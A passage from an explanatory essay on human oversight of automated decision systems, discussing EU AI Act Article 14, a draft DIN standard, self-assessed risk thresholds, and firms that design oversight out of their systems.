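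Article 14 also doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group. AI trading isn't on the high-risk list, so both of the PDPC's examples of infeasible human approval fall outside the EU's main rule on human oversight of AI.

A draft European standard may eventually make Article 14 more specific. The German standards body DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on the time available to react, tests for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

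### Who fills in the numbers?

One objection to all these methods is that organisations score themselves. A lender that wants to avoid paying reviewers can get that result from the formula by assuming that staff will later correct 90% of errors. Ghanem would have the thresholds set by an accountable person outside the team that builds or runs the system, but that person may still work for the same company.

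Organisations know their own costs and cases best, so some self-assessment is unavoidable. Regulators could limit the harm from relying on it by requiring cautious assumptions until there is evidence. A lender that hasn't measured how many errors it later corrects would have to assume that it corrects none. In the first row of the cost table, this assumption raises the value of a check from $1.45 to $10. A lender that hasn't tested its reviewers would have to show that the software is acceptable without them. The lender should also publish the numbers, so that a customer or regulator can see which assumption would change the answer.

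Organisations also shouldn't be able to offset a dangerous weakness with good scores elsewhere. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that a weighted average can always favour a system that is worse on a critical measure. Suppose one program scores 100% on nine measures and zero on reading account numbers, and another scores 85% on all ten. The first has the higher average, 90%, but would send every payment to the wrong account. Setting a separate maximum error rate for each critical item prevents this. Canada's impact levels, by contrast, depend on a total score.

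A harder objection is that organisations can make human oversight infeasible and then use that as an excuse for not providing it. A lender that promises an answer in two seconds leaves no time for human review. A platform that handles millions of cases with 20 employees can say there are too many for them to check.

When a company claims that a decision must be made too quickly for human review, it should be asked what would happen if the decision took an hour or a day. If a child has run into the road, the delay could kill her, so the decision does have to be fast. But a lender that could email a loan applicant tomorrow has chosen to be fast. Similarly, a company that would need 800 reviewers would find oversight expensive but not impossible. The expense may still be a good reason to choose another safeguard, but the company should have to compare it with the harm.

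Article 14 gives this reply some support. The phrase "when technically feasible" applies to the measures a supplier builds into the system, but the general duty to make effective oversight possible has no such exception. On a literal reading, a supplier can't design a high-risk system that nobody can oversee and then rely on that design as a defence. Courts have not yet interpreted the provision, and the standard's section on infeasibility could be more lenient.

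Competition limits what one careful organisation can do. A bank that holds first payments to new recipients for an hour may lose customers to a bank that sends them immediately, even if most people would accept the delay as protection against theft. A regulator could solve this by requiring the same delay from every bank, with an exception for urgent payments that staff have checked by phone.
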